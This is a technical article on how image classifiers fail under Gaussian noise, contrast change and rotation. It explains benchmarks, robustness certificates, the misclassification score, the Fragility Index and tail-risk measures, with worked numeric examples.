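# When image classifiers are confidently wrong: the tail of errors under Gaussian noise, contrast change and rotation

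## Image classifiers, the three corruptions and what a certificate promises

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "ship". Nearly all current ones are neural networks, which compute the label using many adjustable constants that engineers tune on labelled examples. A classifier that does well on clean test pictures often does worse when the same pictures have sensor noise, poor contrast or a slight rotation, and it makes some of its errors with high confidence. Some researchers measure how often and how badly classifiers fail under such changes, while others try to prove a limit on the failures. A statement that proves such a limit is called a certificate.

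### From pixels to a prediction

A network receives a digital picture as a grid of numbers. In CIFAR-10, a widely used collection of colour photographs in ten classes, each picture has 32 by 32 pixels with three brightness values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in all. Programs usually rescale these to run from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright). The network turns them into one raw score per class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest score. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, write the classifier as a function $f$ with a score $f_i(x)$ for each class $i$, and count it as correct on a picture $x$ of true class $t$ when $f_t(x) > f_i(x)$ for every other class $i$.

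Logits can be negative and have no fixed scale. The softmax function converts them into positive numbers that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where $z_i$ is the logit of class $i$. Suppose a three-class network computes the logits 3 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for ship from a photograph of a cat. The exponentials are 20.1, 2.7 and 1, their sum is 23.8, and the probabilities come to about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The prediction is "cat" with a confidence of 0.84, confidence being the largest of the softmax probabilities. Now let some noise change the logits to 1.5, 2.5 and 0. The probabilities become 0.25, 0.69 and 0.06, so the network predicts "dog" with more than two thirds of the total probability behind it. (The lead of the wrong class over the right one, here 0.44, is the misclassification score, the subject of the next section.)

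Doubling the first set of logits, to 6, 2 and 0, doesn't change the ranking but raises the confidence from 0.84 to 0.98. Softmax outputs are therefore probabilities only in the sense that they are non-negative and sum to 1. Researchers call a classifier calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that predictions with confidence 0.98 are right 98 times in 100, and this has to be tested on data.

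Engineers still base decisions on these numbers. In *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations*, Mitra, Kushwaha and Bießmann (2026) studied a pair of networks in which a small one answers if its confidence reaches 0.7 and otherwise passes the picture to a larger one. On CIFAR-10 pictures with the mildest noise, the larger network was right 84% of the time and the small one 67%. Mitra and colleagues estimate that the pair lost about 19 percentage points of recoverable accuracy because noise had made the confidence values unreliable.

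### Noise, contrast and rotation as formulas

A corruption is a change to an image that no attacker chose and that leaves the correct label unchanged. Its strength is called its severity.

Gaussian noise adds an independent random number to every pixel value:

$$x'_k = \mathrm{clip}(x_k + \sigma\varepsilon_k,\ 0,\ 1), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim N(0,1)$$

The standard deviation $\sigma$ sets the severity of the noise, and clipping replaces values below 0 with 0 and values above 1 with 1. For a completely black pixel, half of all draws are negative and are clipped to 0, so the noise brightens the pixel on average, by about 0.04 when $\sigma$ is 0.10. After clipping, the noise is no longer exactly Gaussian, but a proof about Gaussian noise still applies if it treats clipping as the first step of the classifier.

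Contrast change moves each pixel value towards or away from the mean $\mu$ of the image:

$$x'_k = \mu + c\,(x_k - \mu)$$

With a factor $c$ of 0.4 and a mean of 0.5, a bright pixel at 0.9 drops to 0.66 and a dark one at 0.1 rises to 0.34. Factors below 1 reduce contrast, and factors above 1 increase it. In exact arithmetic, dividing each pixel's distance from the mean by $c$ undoes the change. In a stored file the change is only partly reversible, because rounding destroys the finer differences. At $c = 0.05$, the 256 brightness levels of an ordinary image shrink to about 13.

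Rotation moves pixels instead of changing their values, and the usual procedure runs backwards. For each position $(i,j)$ in the new picture, the program computes the point $(u,v)$ in the old picture that the rotation by angle $\theta$ carries there. With the centre at $(a,b)$, the formula in Cohen and colleagues reads

$$u = a + (i-a)\cos\theta + (j-b)\sin\theta, \qquad v = b - (i-a)\sin\theta + (j-b)\cos\theta$$

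The source point rarely falls exactly on a pixel. For example, when a 32-by-32 picture is rotated by 10 degrees about its centre $(16,16)$, the source point for the new position $(26,16)$ is roughly $(25.85, 14.26)$, which lies between four pixels. Bilinear interpolation takes a weighted average of the four, with more weight on the nearer ones. Here the weights are 62% for pixel $(26,14)$, 22% for $(26,15)$, 11% for $(25,14)$ and 4% for $(25,15)$. The averaging blurs the picture slightly. Source points can also fall outside the old picture. *TSS* (2020), a paper on certifying classifiers against image transformations, assigns them the value zero, so the corners of a rotated picture turn black.

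*Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (2022) separates pixelwise transformations, such as contrast and brightness, from interpolated ones, such as rotation. The difference matters for proofs because each pixel value is a straight-line function of $c$ under contrast change, but under rotation it follows a curve with kinks wherever the source point crosses from one group of four pixels into the next.

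### Random corruption and adversarial perturbation

An adversarial perturbation is a change that someone has searched for to make a particular classifier fail. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) defines it by three conditions: the changed picture is still a valid input, its true label is the same as before, and the classifier gets it wrong. Gaussian noise can meet all three by chance, because the definition leaves out the search that separates the two fields of research.

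Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, put the difference into two formulas. Corruption robustness is an average over corruptions $g$ drawn according to how often they occur,

$$\mathbb{E}_{g}\big[\Pr_{(x,y)}(f(g(x)) = y)\big]$$

where $f$ now stands for the predicted label and $y$ for the true one. Adversarial robustness is a minimum, $\min_{\|\delta\|<b} \Pr_{(x,y)}(f(x+\delta)=y)$, over all added changes $\delta$ smaller than a budget $b$. Attackers normally go further and pick a separate $\delta$ for each picture.

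The budget is usually a limit on the size of the pixel changes, which suits corruptions poorly. Muthukumar and colleagues show a photograph of a rose hip under Gaussian noise, motion blur and changed saturation. The largest pixel change is 240 out of 255 in each case, yet the photograph still shows a rose hip. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) point out in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* that a barely noticeable rotation can also change many pixel values a great deal.

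Their experiments also used one family of changes in both roles: rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with shifts of up to about 10% of the image width. Randomly chosen changes from this family lowered accuracy by up to 30%. They then tried all 775 combinations on a grid of angles and shifts and counted a picture as misclassified if any of them caused an error. Accuracy of standard networks fell from 93% to 3% on CIFAR-10 and from 76% to 31% on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. These networks are old, and the exact figures are a poor guide to current ones, but the gap between random draws and a complete search follows from arithmetic. If 2% of the allowed changes cause an error on some picture, one random draw finds an error 2% of the time, 10 draws find at least one 18% of the time, 100 draws do so 87% of the time, and a complete search always does. *Invariance-inducing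 regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) shows such a case, a picture that a standard network classifies correctly at most angles on the grid but labels "airplane" at another.

### The standard benchmarks

Most published figures on corruption come from a few public collections of corrupted pictures. Hendrycks and Dietterich built the best known, ImageNet-C, by applying 15 types of corruption at five severities to the ImageNet validation pictures. They made CIFAR-10-C in the same way from the 10,000 test pictures of CIFAR-10, with four extra types for a total of 19. Both collections include Gaussian noise and contrast change but not rotation. Because of that gap, *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes ?* (2019) introduced its own benchmark. Rotation does appear in ImageNet-P, a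 companion set of short sequences in which a picture changes slightly from frame to frame, but the measure used there is how often the prediction flips.

In *MNIST-C*, Mu and Gilmer (2019) did the same for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They chose 15 corruptions from a pool of 31 and fixed one severity for each. The 15 include rotation and two kinds of noise, neither of them Gaussian. Contrast change was in the pool, but they did not choose it.

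| Benchmark | Gaussian noise | Contrast | Rotation | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | yes | yes | no | five levels |
| CIFAR-10-C | yes | yes | no | five levels |
| MNIST-C | no | extras only | yes | one level |
| ImageNet-P | yes | no | yes | sequences of over 30 frames |

None of the four covers all three corruptions, so anyone comparing the corruptions on the same classifier has to generate at least some of the images.

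The severity levels are labels, with no common unit behind them. The software library yamle includes an adapted version of the original ImageNet-C code, with these settings:

| Severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise $\sigma$, ImageNet size | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Noise $\sigma$, CIFAR size | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Contrast $c$, ImageNet size | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
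| Contrast $c$, CIFAR size | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.15 |

The strongest Gaussian noise in CIFAR-10-C is weaker per pixel than the second level in ImageNet-C. Both datasets only reduce contrast, so results on them don't show how classifiers handle increased contrast.

The severity levels also don't reflect how often such pictures occur in practice. Mu and Gilmer set each severity to expose weaknesses in current networks while keeping the digit readable to a person. Their simple network scored 99.22% on clean digits and 93.73% on rotated ones, an eightfold rise in errors, but a different choice of angles would have given a different multiple. At the highest severities, it is also an assumption that the original label still applies. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe their corruptions as ranging from "negligible to pulverizing". In *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*,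 Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026) use the CIFAR-10 sets because the task stays fixed, but they add that they did not independently test whether the relation between picture and label survives.

The usual summary figure for ImageNet-C is the sum of a network's error rates over the five severities, divided by the same sum for AlexNet, an early network. For ResNet-50, a common later design, the figure is 80% on Gaussian noise and 71% on contrast. An error counts the same whether the wrong class won narrowly or by a wide margin. For ImageNet-P, Hendrycks and Dietterich deliberately left out the predicted probabilities because networks differ in calibration. Studying confident errors therefore requires the individual outputs.

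### Two sources of chance

A test on corrupted pictures involves chance twice: in which picture arrives, and in which corruption happens to it. For a single picture $x$ with true label $y$, the failure probability is

$$q(x) = \Pr_{g}\big(f(g(x)) \neq y\big)$$

with the picture fixed and only the corruption $g$ random. Averaging $q(x)$ over pictures gives the failure probability of the classifier as a whole. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, defines a local and a global measure along these lines, except that he compares the corrupted prediction with the clean prediction instead of the true label. On his definition a classifier that is steadily wrong about a picture counts as robust there.

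An overall failure probability of 10% can mean that every picture fails on one draw in ten, or that one picture in ten fails on every draw while the rest never fail. Taking several noisy photographs of the same scene and using the majority label would remove most of the errors in the first case but none in the second.

The benchmarks cannot distinguish these cases because they use a fixed noise draw for each picture. The data page *CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P* (2019) describes files with one block of 10,000 test pictures per severity, so each picture has one noisy copy at each level. The ImageNet-C instructions, which appear in ecosyste.ms' *Corruption and Perturbation Robustness (ICLR 2019)*, strongly favor testing on the saved files over generating new corruptions, so that everyone gets the same result. One draw per picture is enough to estimate the overall failure rate, since the standard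 error is 0.3 percentage points with 10,000 pictures and a 10% failure rate. But it gives only a single success or failure per picture from which to estimate $q(x)$.

The three corruptions also differ in how much randomness they involve. Gaussian noise on a CIFAR-10 image takes 3,072 random numbers, even at a fixed severity. Contrast change and rotation are deterministic once $c$ or the angle is fixed, so a failure probability for them makes sense only if we specify a distribution for $c$ or the angle.

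### Two kinds of certificate

A probabilistic certificate gives an upper bound on the failure probability and a confidence level for that bound. For example, a classifier might be certified, with 99.9% confidence, to err on fewer than 1% of the rotations of a given picture when the angle is drawn uniformly from −30 to 30 degrees. A worst-case certificate rules out every error within a range. Cohen and colleagues state theirs "for all" angles between two limits, and prove it by showing that the true class's lowest possible score is higher than every other class's highest possible score.

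If the classifier fails only between 12.0 and 12.3 degrees, the failure probability is 0.5%. The probabilistic statement is true, but no worst-case certificate can exist for the full range. A worst-case certificate guarantees zero failure probability for any distribution of angles inside the range, but does not cover angles outside it. Such certificates are awkward to apply to Gaussian noise because Gaussian values have no upper limit, so some draws will exceed any small limit on the pixel changes.

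Researchers disagree about which kind of guarantee is worth having. Cohen and colleagues, who work on runway detection for landing aircraft, rule out random-sampling methods because their application needs a guarantee without exceptions. Zhao argues that keeping the risk below an acceptable threshold is often enough when nobody is attacking the system. That approach requires a distribution of corruptions similar to the one the system encounters in use, and for camera angles or lighting that distribution is often a guess.

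## The misclassification score: how far a wrong class beats the right one

The misclassification score measures how far a wrong class beats the right one, which a failure probability leaves out. For a picture $x$ with true label $y$, it is the highest output among the wrong classes minus the output of the true class:

$$s(x,y) = \max_{k \neq y} f_k(x) - f_y(x)$$

The prediction is wrong when the score is positive and right when it is negative. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) calls the same formula "margin loss" and counts a tie, where the score is zero, as an error. Many papers reverse the sign and call the result the margin. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, 2024) calls it class confidence.

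*Distributionally Robust Safety Verification of Neural Networks via Worst-Case CVaR* (Kishida, 2025) gives an example from handwritten digits. A small network with 98% test accuracy received an oddly written 6. Its output was 3.52 for the digit 6, 5.22 for the digit 8 and negative for every other digit. The score is 5.22 − 3.52 = 1.70.

### Logits and probabilities

The score can be computed from logits, where it has no upper or lower limit, or from softmax probabilities, where it stays between −1 and 1. The table uses the three-class network from the introduction and a photograph of a cat. Its last two columns show measures that people sometimes confuse with the score.

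| Case | Logits (cat, dog, ship) | Score on logits | Score on probabilities | Cross-entropy | Top probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3, 1, 0 | −2.0 | −0.73 | 0.17 | 0.84 |
| Narrow error | 2, 2.2, 0 | 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.52 |
| Clear error | 1.5, 2.5, 0 | 1.0 | 0.44 | 1.37 | 0.69 |
| Confident error | 0.5, 4, 0 | 3.5 | 0.92 | 3.55 | 0.95 |

Softmax keeps the classes in the same order, so the two versions always agree in sign. If $s_z$ is the score on logits, $s_p$ the score on probabilities and $p_y$ the probability of the true class, then

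$$s_p = p_y\,(e^{s_z} - 1)$$

A confident error is one whose probability score exceeds a stated threshold, such as 0.5. The "clear error" scores just under 0.5, although the wrong class had 69% of the probability. If the winning wrong class has probability $P$, the true class has between 0 and $1-P$, so the score lies between $2P-1$ and $P$. A wrong prediction always passes the 0.5 threshold if $P$ is above 0.75 and never does if $P$ is below 0.5. With softmax, Kishida's misread digit would score 0.67 to 0.69, making it a confident error.

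The logit and probability versions of the score can rank two errors differently. Suppose the true class, the winning class and a third class have logits 0, 2 and −8 on picture P, and 0, 4 and 3.5 on picture R. R is the worse error by logit score (4 against 2), but P is worse by probability score (0.76 against 0.60), because the third class has 37% of the probability on R. This can't happen with only two classes, because the probability score is then $\tanh(s_z/2)$, which always rises with the logit score $s_z$.

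### Three related measures

The 0/1 error, which accuracy counts, keeps only the sign of the score. All three errors in the table count as 1.

Engineers usually train classifiers by minimising cross-entropy, $-\ln p_y$, which depends only on the probability $p_y$ of the true class. A wrong prediction can therefore have a lower cross-entropy than a right one. If the true class has probability 0.45 and a wrong class has 0.55, the prediction is wrong and the cross-entropy is 0.80. If the true class has 0.40 and two wrong classes have 0.30 each, the prediction is right and the cross-entropy is 0.92. With ten classes, any cross-entropy between 0.69 and 2.30 can belong to either a right or a wrong prediction. The misclassification score separates right predictions from wrong ones exactly at zero.

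Another difference is that the top predicted probability requires no label. In the table, 0.95 belongs to an error, but a correct prediction could have the same value. The label-free margin, the highest logit minus the second highest, can also be the same for a correct prediction and an error. For a correct prediction, this margin equals the misclassification score with the sign reversed. For an error, it can be smaller than the score because the true class may rank third or lower.

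In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) tested how well these label-free measures detect errors. They used four older networks, pre-trained on ImageNet and fitted with a new last layer, on three collections of natural images and one of retinal scans. They measured detection by the AUC, here the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction gets a higher value than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. The AUC was 0.876 for the top probability and 0.874 for the label-free margin. Confident errors were harder to find without labels than errors in general. Among predictions with a top probability of at least 0.90 (about 600 per run, with 15 errors), the AUC of the margin was only 0.773.

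Two pictures with the same top probability can have different margins. A top probability of 0.50 may come with one other class at 0.49 or with fifty others at 0.01 each. *Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling* (2025) grouped pictures by margin and found that calibration differed between the groups even at comparable confidence.

### Distance to the decision boundary

The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the prediction switches from one class to another. A picture's distance from it is the size of the smallest pixel change that alters the prediction. This distance is never negative, even for a misclassified picture. It also has different units from the score, and the conversion between them depends on how fast the outputs change as the pixels change.

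If any pixel change of size $d$ alters the margin by at most $L\,d$, a margin of $m$ can't reach zero within a distance of $m/L$. The number $L$ is called a Lipschitz constant. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) builds on this rule, and *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models* (2026) has a local version, with a constant for the neighbourhood of one picture. The margin alone is a poor guide to distance, because a margin of 2 guarantees a distance of 0.2 if $L$ is 10 but only 0.02 if $L$ is 100.

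Kalita and Singh prove a related fact about the logits. For a prediction to change, the leading logit must fall and a rival must rise by a combined amount at least as large as the margin. That combined amount is at most $\sqrt{2}$ times the length of the overall change in the logits. A prediction can therefore change only if

$$\text{margin} \le \sqrt{2}\,\|\Delta z\|_2$$

where $\Delta z$ is the change in the logits. The size of the pixel change does not appear in this condition, and in Kalita and Singh's measurements it was a poor guide. On CIFAR-10, a 10% increase in contrast moved the pictures by 7.6 on average (the Euclidean distance, after enlargement to the network's input size) and changed 2.5% of predictions. Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.01$ moved them by only 2.6 but changed 6.1%. A rotation by 2 degrees moved them by 15.2 and changed 9.8%.

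In some networks, the logit margin does track an image's distance to the decision boundary. In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) call a network margin-consistent if the margin and the distance always rank images in the same order. They prove that a network is margin-consistent if and only if, for any given distance, some threshold on the logit margin perfectly separates the images closer to the boundary from those farther away.

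Ngnawé and colleagues then tested 19 networks for CIFAR-10 and 13 for CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. All had gone through adversarial training, which uses perturbed pictures. Computing exact distances is infeasible for networks this large, so they ran an attack that searches for the smallest change that alters the predicted class. They measured agreement by Kendall's $\tau$, the share of picture pairs that both measures put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For 30 of the 32 networks, $\tau$ was between 0.68 and 0.85, so the measures agreed on the order of 84% to 93% of pairs. For five ImageNet networks, $\tau$ was between 0.63 and 0.78.

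The remaining two networks, both for CIFAR-10, had values of 0.28 and 0.43. A margin threshold set to catch 95% of the pictures within 8/255 of the boundary falsely flagged about 83% of the other pictures on these two networks, compared with 12% to 33% on the other networks. Both exceptions were trained with methods that directly enlarge the pixel distance, but two cases are too few to establish a cause. Adding a small network trained on pictures with known distances raised the two values to 0.57 and 0.62.

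This result is hard to apply to noise, contrast and rotation for three reasons. First, in networks without adversarial training, almost every picture is close to the boundary, so the distance hardly distinguishes one picture from another. Second, Ngnawé and colleagues tested only clean pictures like those in the training set and left other inputs to later work. Third, the distance is measured only in the worst direction. How often random noise causes an error depends on the share of a picture's surroundings that lies on the wrong side of the boundary, and this share can differ greatly between two pictures at the same distance.

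### Hard cases for the score

The score can be low when two wrong classes split the probability. Suppose the true class gets 0.10 and two wrong classes get 0.45 each. The score is 0.35, below the threshold for a confident error, even though 90% of the probability is on wrong classes. If a single wrong class had the whole 0.90, the score would be 0.80. Cross-entropy is 2.30 in both cases. The lower score makes sense for a system that acts on the predicted label, because a top probability of 0.45 signals doubt. Cross-entropy is better for studying how much probability the true class receives.

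Near-synonymous labels cause the opposite problem. ImageNet has separate classes for "sunglass" and "sunglasses". If a picture labelled "sunglass" gets 0.05 for that class and 0.90 for "sunglasses", the score is 0.85, a confident error of no practical importance. Adding up the probabilities of synonymous classes before computing the score removes this error, but it can also create new ones. If the true class gets 0.40 and two synonymous wrong classes get 0.30 each, the prediction is right before merging and wrong after it, by 0.60 to 0.40. Researchers therefore need to settle the label list before counting errors.

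Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number $T$, usually to improve calibration. This also divides the logit score by $T$ and moves the probability score towards zero as $T$ rises, but neither score changes sign. The confident error in the table has a probability score of 0.92 at $T = 1$, 0.63 at $T = 2$ and 0.33 at $T = 4$. At $T = 4$ it no longer counts as a confident error, although the predicted class is the same. A count of confident errors is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the temperature.

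Temperature can also change the ranking of errors. At $T = 3$, picture P from the earlier example drops from 0.76 to 0.31 and picture R from 0.60 to 0.35, so R becomes the worse error. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) gives a similar example for the top probability, in which values of 0.576 and 0.512 become 0.411 and 0.428. Every pair whose values cross between $T = 1$ and the chosen $T$ ends up in the opposite order, so the number of reversals has to be measured. The paper argues that reversals affect only a vanishingly small subset of pictures because two confidence values are equal only at isolated temperatures, but this does not limit how many pairs cross within that range.

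Kalita and Singh found that temperature scaling left the average AUC of the top probability at 0.876. But in *Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing* (2026), a study of ten networks of another type, temperature scaling removed 66% of the difference between the softmax confidence margin and a rival confidence measure. The effect seems to depend on how large the logits were before scaling.

Logit scores from two networks can't be compared without some correction for scale. The thresholds that Ngnawé and colleagues needed to catch 95% of the pictures near the boundary ranged from 1.20 for one CIFAR-10 network to 11.04 for another. A picture with a logit margin of 2 would be above the first network's threshold but would be flagged as near the boundary in the second. Softmax doesn't solve this, because its outputs depend on the same scale. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) points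 out that rescaling a network's logits can make its softmax confidence look better or worse at separating right from wrong predictions without changing its accuracy.

One remedy is to divide the logit score by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* lists this "difference of logits ratio" among its losses. The ratio is −0.67, 0.09, 0.40 and 0.88 for the four cases in the table, and doubling all the logits doesn't change it. However, the division also discards the absolute size of the gaps between logits. With logits of 0 for the true class, 0.1 for the winner and −0.01 for the third class, the ratio is 0.91, though softmax gives each class about a third of the probability.

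### The Fragility Index

Two classifiers can make the same number of errors but differ in how confident those errors are. Cui, Long and colleagues (2025) show this in *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* with two classifiers, A and B, and four samples. Each classifier assigns every sample a probability of being positive, as a test for a disease might. The table adds the misclassification score of each classifier's one error.

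| Classifier | Positive samples | Negative samples | Accuracy | AUC | Score of the error | Fragility Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6, 0.9 | 0.2, 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.4 | 0.073 |
| B | 0.6, 0.9 | 0.1, 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.163 |

Here the AUC is the share of positive–negative pairs in which the positive sample gets the higher probability, three out of four for both classifiers. The average misclassification score doesn't separate them either. It is −0.3 for both, because B makes up for its worse error by being surer about the other negative sample. With a threshold of 0.5, only B makes a confident error. (A tail average, the mean over a worst fraction of cases, would also tell them apart.)

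The Fragility Index starts from the ranking error of a pair, $\varepsilon = p(x^-) - p(x^+)$, the probability given to a negative sample minus the probability given to a positive one. For A the four ranking errors are −0.7, −0.4, −0.2 and 0.1, and for B they are −0.8, −0.5, −0.1 and 0.2. The data give each pair the same weight. Now let the weights shift towards the badly ranked pairs, so that the average ranking error rises. The index is the smallest rate $k$ at which an allowance must grow with the size of the shift to cover that rise:

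$$\mathrm{FI}(p;\tau) = \inf\{k > 0 : \mathbb{E}_Q[\varepsilon] \le \tau + k\,D(Q,\hat{Q}) \text{ for all } Q\}$$

Here $\hat{Q}$ is the distribution of pairs in the data, $Q$ is any other distribution, $D$ measures how far apart the two are, and $\tau$ is a target for the average ranking error, often 0. If $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of this kind, the index is the solution of

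$$k \ln \mathbb{E}_{\hat{Q}}\big[e^{\varepsilon/k}\big] = \tau$$

provided that $\tau$ lies between the average and the largest ranking error. With $\tau = 0$, the average of $e^{\varepsilon/k}$ has to equal 1. For A and $k = 0.073$, the pair with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ contributes 3.93 and the other three together about 0.07, a total of 4 over four pairs. The one badly ranked pair settles the result almost by itself.

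Cui and colleagues also prove that the share of pairs with a ranking error of at least $\theta$ is at most $e^{-(\theta-\tau)/\mathrm{FI}}$. For $\theta = 0.5$, this bound is 0.1% for A and 4.7% for B. In a larger simulated example, a logistic regression and a random forest had similar AUCs of about 0.904, but the logistic regression had an index of 0.211 against the forest's 0.125 because its mistakes were more confident. For more than two classes, the index is the average over all ordered pairs of classes (90 for CIFAR-10).

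The index compares samples with each other and never with the decision threshold, so it cannot replace the misclassification score. Suppose a classifier gives two positive samples scores of 0.90 and 0.95 and two negative samples 0.80 and 0.85. Both positive samples score above both negative ones, so the index with $\tau = 0$ is zero. Yet at the usual cut-off of 0.5, the classifier labels both negative samples positive, with misclassification scores of 0.6 and 0.7. Cui and colleagues chose the ranking error to match the AUC and note that their construction also works with other error measures.

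### Labels and costs

The misclassification score requires the true label, so it can be computed on labelled test sets but not on the unlabelled pictures that arrive in daily use, where only label-free measures such as the top probability are available. On heavily corrupted test pictures, the original label may no longer apply, so a picture with no right answer can still get a large positive score and be counted as an error. Mislabelled pictures distort the score even more, since a network that is confidently right about one gets a score near 1. Anyone who studies the worst 1% of cases should check for mislabelled pictures first.

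The score also leaves out how serious an error is. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen offer a guarantee against a single specified wrong class, noting that a network's designers may accept a perturbed dog being labelled as a cat but not as a truck. The score allows the same adjustment if the maximum runs only over the wrong classes that matter. *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing* (2023) includes the severity of errors in the certificate itself, and one of its tests treats errors on ImageNet's street signs and traffic lights as the serious ones. In either approach, someone who knows the application has to decide how serious each error is, because the network's outputs contain no information about severity.

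## The average and the tail of the score distribution

A test set gives one misclassification score per picture, or many if the test repeats a random corruption on each picture. These scores form the score distribution. The same corruption can affect the distribution's average and its upper end, the tail, very differently, so a test that reports only an average may miss most of the damage.

### Quantile, exceedance probability and tail average

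Let $S$ be the score of a randomly chosen case. The exceedance probability, written $\Pr(S > t)$, is the share of cases that score above a threshold $t$. At $t = 0$ it is the error rate, and at $t = 0.5$ it is the share of cases that are confident errors.

A quantile starts from the share and gives the threshold. The $\alpha$-quantile is the lowest score that at least a share $\alpha$ of the cases do not exceed:

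$$q_\alpha = \min\{t : \Pr(S \le t) \ge \alpha\}$$

The median is $q_{0.5}$. High quantiles such as $q_{0.95}$ mark where the tail begins but don't depend on how bad the cases beyond them are.

The tail average does. It is the mean score of the worst fraction $\varepsilon$ of cases, and its usual name in finance is conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark for robustness to random perturbations, gives a formula equivalent to this one:

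$$T_\varepsilon = \min_a \left\{ a + \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(S - a,\, 0)\big] \right\}$$

The minimum lies at $a = q_{1-\varepsilon}$. The second term is then the average amount by which scores exceed that quantile, divided by $\varepsilon$, the fraction of cases in the tail. The formula is useful when many cases share one score, because then no threshold cuts off exactly the worst 5%.

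### An example with 1,000 images

Suppose a network gives 950 of 1,000 clean images a probability score of −0.9 and the other 50 a score of +0.2. After a corruption, 940 score −0.92, 20 score +0.2 and 40 score +0.9.

| Measure | Clean | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | −0.845 | −0.825 |
| Median score | −0.90 | −0.92 |
| 95% quantile | −0.90 | 0.20 |
| Error rate (score above 0) | 5% | 6% |
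| Confident errors (score above 0.5) | 0% | 4% |
| Average of the worst 5% | 0.20 | 0.76 |

The worst 5% of the corrupted images are the 40 at 0.9 and ten of those at 0.2, so their average score is (36 + 2)/50 = 0.76. The formula with $a = 0.2$ gives the same value, $0.2 + (0.04 \times 0.7)/0.05 = 0.76$.

The mean hardly moves because the worst 5% of scores have a weight of only 0.05, so a rise of 0.56 in their average adds 0.028 to the mean. The other 950 scores fall slightly on average, which lowers the mean by 0.008. The median improves. The 95% quantile jumps only because the error rate has passed 5%. It would be 0.20 even if all 60 errors were narrow ones.

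The result also depends on which quantity is averaged. With two classes, a score $s$ means that the true class has probability $(1-s)/2$, so each image's cross-entropy can be calculated from its score. The corruption nearly doubles the average cross-entropy, from 0.095 to 0.177, and the 40 confident errors account for about two thirds of the new average. After the corruption, a correct prediction has a cross-entropy of only 0.04, compared with 3.0 for a confident error. In the mean score, each correct prediction contributes −0.92, which is enough to offset a confident error.

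Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019), in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, define a general average of this kind, the statistically robust risk:

$$r = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{X' \sim p(\cdot|X)}\big[\phi(f(X'), Y)\big]\Big]$$

The inner average is over random corruptions $X'$ of one image $X$, and the outer average is over images. The loss $\phi$ can be any measure of error. With the 0/1 error, $r$ is the overall failure probability, and with cross-entropy, it is the average training loss on corrupted images. Wang and colleagues remark that a small subset of non-robust images typically accounts for most of this risk, which fits the cross-entropy of the corrupted images above. The mean score can therefore stay almost the same while another average over the same images changes noticeably.

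### When failures concentrate in the tail

The claim that corruption does its damage in the tail combines three premises:

1. The network classifies most clean images correctly and by a large margin.
2. The corruption changes most scores by much less than that margin.
3. A minority of scores cross zero and end up far above it.

If all three hold, the mean stays nearly constant while the tail average rises. Testing them together would require scores for the same images with and without each corruption. No published study appears to report the full distribution of these scores for Gaussian noise, contrast change and rotation together. Kalita and Singh come closest. They applied all three corruptions to the same images, but only at mild strengths, and they report changed labels and confidence instead of the full distribution.

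Their data partly support the premise that margins are large. In a typical run, about 600 of 1,000 clean images had a top probability of at least 0.90, which puts the correct ones at a score of −0.8 or lower. The other 40% had smaller margins. The premise can also fail completely. One network, whose last layer was trained for only 50 steps, was right 79% of the time with an average confidence of 0.255, so most of its margins must have been small and few of its errors could have been confident.

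The average change in top-class confidence was between 0.02 and 0.08 for the four older networks in the study, over six mild image changes that included noise, contrast and rotation. On STL-10, which has larger object photographs than CIFAR-10, a 10% increase in contrast changed 0.7% of predicted labels, noise with $\sigma = 0.01$ changed 1.8% and a 2-degree rotation changed 3.6%. But the same noise changed 21.9% of the labels on retinal scans. A severity that is harmless for one kind of picture can therefore be serious for another, so a fixed $\sigma$ doesn't guarantee small changes in the scores.

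The idea that scores cross zero and go far beyond it has the weakest support. Kalita and Singh found that logits moved about as far for images with small margins as for images with large ones (the rank correlation between movement and margin was −0.02), so the labels that changed were mostly on images whose scores were already near zero. A score that starts near zero and moves a typical distance should end up near zero, which makes the error a narrow one.

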